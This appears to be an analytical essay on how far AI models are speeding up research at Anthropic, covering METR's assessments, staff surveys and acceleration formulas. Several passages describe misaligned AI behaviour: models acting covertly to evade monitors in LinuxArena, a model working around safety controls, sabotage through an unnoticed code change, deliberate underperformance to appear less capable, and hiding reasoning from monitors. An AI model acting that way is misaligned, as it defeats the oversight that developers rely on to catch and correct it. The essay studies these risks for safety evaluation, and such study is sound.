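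CoBench tests whether a model can diagnose a problem. It does not require the model to fix anything or decide what to research next, so even a score of 95% would not establish that the model could replace a researcher. A low score is more informative if the model made full use of its abilities. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 scored below Opus 5 partly because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations with the same budget, but Anthropic doubts that this affected the score much.

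METR also tested Mythos 5.1 over ten working days and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. The model was especially impressive at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result is a number it can check repeatedly. It was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. Models in *TASTE* similarly had trouble ranking research proposals. METR suspects that feedback in much AI research is sparser and takes more resources to get than in its tests, so researchers have to predict what will work and find their own ways to check. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

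Mythos 5.2 followed in November. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought, with some uncertainty, that full automation of AI research was still unlikely. METR made these observations in September, before finishing a much longer study of Anthropic's own records.

### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic has also tried to use surveys to measure its staff's experience. Its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, relied largely on a survey of 16 people to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed this argument and found the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had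 also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

With 16 people, one answer shifts the result by about six percentage points. Even if all 16 had said the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of the wider staff might have disagreed, at 95% confidence and assuming a random sample. Anthropic's survey for the Mythos Preview system card in April had 18 people, which lowers that figure only to 15%. A much larger sample would measure the staff's opinions more precisely, but it would not show whether those opinions were right.

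METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. On the February report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

METR's more basic objection was that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A survey on whether a model can replace a researcher cannot detect this, because a researcher who works three times as fast with the model's help will still answer no.

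When Anthropic asked about speed for Mythos Preview, its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (geometric mean). Anthropic estimated that the effect on its overall progress was less than a factor of two. METR, whose comments appear in the card for Mythos 5.1, suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

### Autonomous enough to be a danger

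Anthropic reached a different conclusion about the same model under its misalignment threshold. This threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and to hide that they are doing so. Such a system could act in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, whether or not anyone intended it. Anthropic says the threshold applies to Mythos 5.1 and to some of its earlier models. In April, it said the same of Mythos Preview and, in the same card, denied that the model could dramatically accelerate research.

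A model could be capable of sabotage and still be unable to replace a research team. Replacing the team requires a model to do nearly everything the team does, to a high standard and for months, while sabotage might require only one well-chosen change to code that nobody reads closely.

For this threshold, Anthropic can't cite the model's need for guidance as reassurance. It argues instead that its models have limited ability to act covertly, that it expects little harm from their known faults, and that it monitors what they do. One of its tests, LinuxArena, measures how often a model succeeds in acting covertly without a monitoring model catching it. With reasoning off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time against the weaker monitor in use when Anthropic assessed it. With reasoning on, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time and Mythos Preview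 15%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place when it was assessed.

That conclusion depends partly on the improved monitor, so it judges the model and its supervision together. The staff who correct the model's research also help limit the damage it could do. If they trusted the model more and checked it less, the risk from misalignment could rise even though the model's abilities had not changed.

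Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. It rated the risk "very low" until August, when it raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and in those cases it showed no sign of pursuing a goal of its own.

### How research can speed up while people stay involved

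A model can save researchers a great deal of time even if they have to check everything it does. Suppose that an engineer needs four hours to diagnose a fault but only 20 minutes to tell whether a proposed diagnosis is right. If a model's diagnoses are right 60% of the time, the engineer spends an average of

20 + 0.4 × 240 = 116 minutes

on each fault, instead of 240. The engineer works about twice as fast with a model that is wrong 40% of the time and that would fall far short of 85% on a test like CoBench. (These numbers are invented.)

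Anthropic's engineers already work somewhat like this. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 they produced about eight times as many lines of code per day as before, with the engineer directing and reviewing the work. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Doubling researchers' speed would not double AI progress, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster they would have to work. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Suppose that a share s of past growth came from computing power, which keeps growing at the same rate, and that algorithms now improve m times as fast as before. Then

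overall speed-up = s + (1 − s) × m.

Overall progress doubles when m is 3 if s is one half, or when m is 2.5 if s is one third. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and faster researchers don't automatically get more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, m is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so an m of 3 requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the requirement at four to nine times at first. The requirement then rises to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

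The same formula helps explain how the staff could report a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview while Anthropic estimated an overall speed-up of less than two. The square root of 4 is 2, so with s at one half, the overall speed-up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

A tenfold speed-up would cross Anthropic's threshold even if people still corrected the model on every project. A researcher who once spent ten days on a project would now spend one, and could spend all of that day choosing the goal, checking results and correcting the model.

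The hours that people must spend on a project limit how much it can speed up. If they still have to put in a quarter of the time the project used to take, they can be at most four times as fast. In Cotra's model, a fourfold speed-up would be about the minimum needed to double overall progress. So a developer who wants to use dependence as evidence against acceleration should record how many hours people spend on a given amount of research, because the fact that people still step in, like the number of times they do, is very weak evidence.

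### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed-up from outside. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

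The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

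METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up.

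Two months earlier, Anthropic had interpreted its own index differently. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it said that Mythos Preview's large gain looked like a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line, after which progress continued at its old pace. This is hard to settle from a single year's gain. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year and then gain 19 in one year. Either progress is now 1.9 times as fast, or a one-time jump added 9 points to the usual 10. If progress is faster, the next year's gain should also be 19 points, whereas after a one-time jump it should return to 10.

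More data points within the year can help distinguish between the two explanations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule it out. METR also reported no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

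All of this applies best to work with clear answers. METR's estimate rests heavily on benchmarks, and models are weakest at the judgement that benchmarks tend to leave out. If research is increasingly delayed while people decide what is worth trying, the acceleration could slow without any change in the index. Later that month, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest capability results under a title that includes the warning that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

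### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

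METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for acceleration.

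Part of the disagreement is about what the threshold means. According to Cotra's summary of the policy that took effect in July, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

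A stricter reading would count only the part of the acceleration that AI caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.72 times the old rate. Anthropic would still be slightly below two, but the uncertainty in METR's estimate is far larger than the gap.

When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects this decision, pointing out that METR had published its estimate only days before. He accepts most of Anthropic's other judgements about the model, including those on biological weapons and misalignment, but complains that the company collects a lot of data and then decides largely on a general impression.

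Anthropic has reasonable points on its side. Its threshold requires a sustained acceleration, and one year of data that may include a single jump is little evidence of that. It says its indicators lag behind events, so it could be slow to notice an acceleration, but it also has to be careful about recent changes. It attributed the gains of Mythos Preview in particular to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and METR also thinks such causes mattered in late 2025. Crossing the threshold would not prove that the risk was high, since the policy allows for safeguards that keep it low. The company has also been open about its uncertainty, writing in April that it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

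But none of this depends on whether staff still have to correct the model. Either substitution or acceleration is enough to cross the threshold, and the most prominent evidence in Anthropic's system card, that Mythos 5.1 can't replace researchers, bears only on substitution. A company could be right that its model can't replace researchers, and the model could still cross the threshold through acceleration.

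Anthropic's wording also places the burden of proof on those who think the threshold has been crossed. Saying that it does "not observe" a doubling doesn't show that none has occurred. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the index data can't settle the question with confidence. If a threshold is meant to give warning, it seems more sensible to act when a doubling is plausible than to wait until it is certain.

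A developer can also change its thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that the developer would modify a threshold or otherwise ignore it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would act if a model was obviously risky without technically crossing one. He would prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because otherwise it is not much of a commitment.

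### Why a need for help does not rule out risk

A developer tests a model with the tools available at the time, and better tools can make the same model more capable. In one of its biology tests, Anthropic asked models to design RNA sequences, first from scratch and then with eight graded reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had the reports, more time and a larger budget. The extra time may account for some of the gain, but the model was unchanged.

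The tools can also reduce how often people have to step in. Anthropic saw fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1 than from earlier models, and credits both better alignment and stronger controls on potentially destructive commands. A company could add such tools and controls at any time, so a case for safety that depends on how much help a model needs could fail between one system card and the next.

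Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem, because it makes a capable model look dependent. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold, that every model below it fails a certain test, and that a model above it fails with probability q. If the model fails, the probability that it is above the threshold becomes

0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8).

If q is 0.05, the answer is about 1%, and the developer can be fairly relaxed. If a capable model has an even chance of hiding its ability, q is at least 0.5 and the answer is at least 11%. The test result is the same in both cases, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

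While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found no cases of it underperforming on purpose. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model is also among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Developers should therefore put less weight on a poor score as their models become better at concealment.

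Many harms also do not require reliability. A model that succeeds at one cyberattack in 20 would be useless as an employee, and its time horizon at a 50% success rate would be very short for that kind of work. But an attacker who tried it on 100 similar targets, with independent results, would have a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one, and would not need to correct the 95 or so failures. This is probably the largest difference between useful work and harm, because an employer has to deal with each of an agent's failures, while an attacker can often ignore them.

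Repeated attempts help a model less when someone is watching. A model that tries to sabotage its developer might reveal itself the first time it fails, and the developer could then restrict it. Dependence on people is more reassuring in that case, but only because they can notice and respond.

Dependence on correction is also better evidence when the person who wants to cause harm can't supply the corrections. Anthropic relies on this in its judgement about novel biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. In Anthropic's tests, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. A group without a specialist would therefore get plans with serious flaws it could not see.

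Even this protection is partial. In a defensive exercise, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group had five teams of biologists and AI experts plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Teams with specialists in plant disease scored only slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting minor technical problems and suggesting alternatives, which a well-resourced group could hire someone to do.
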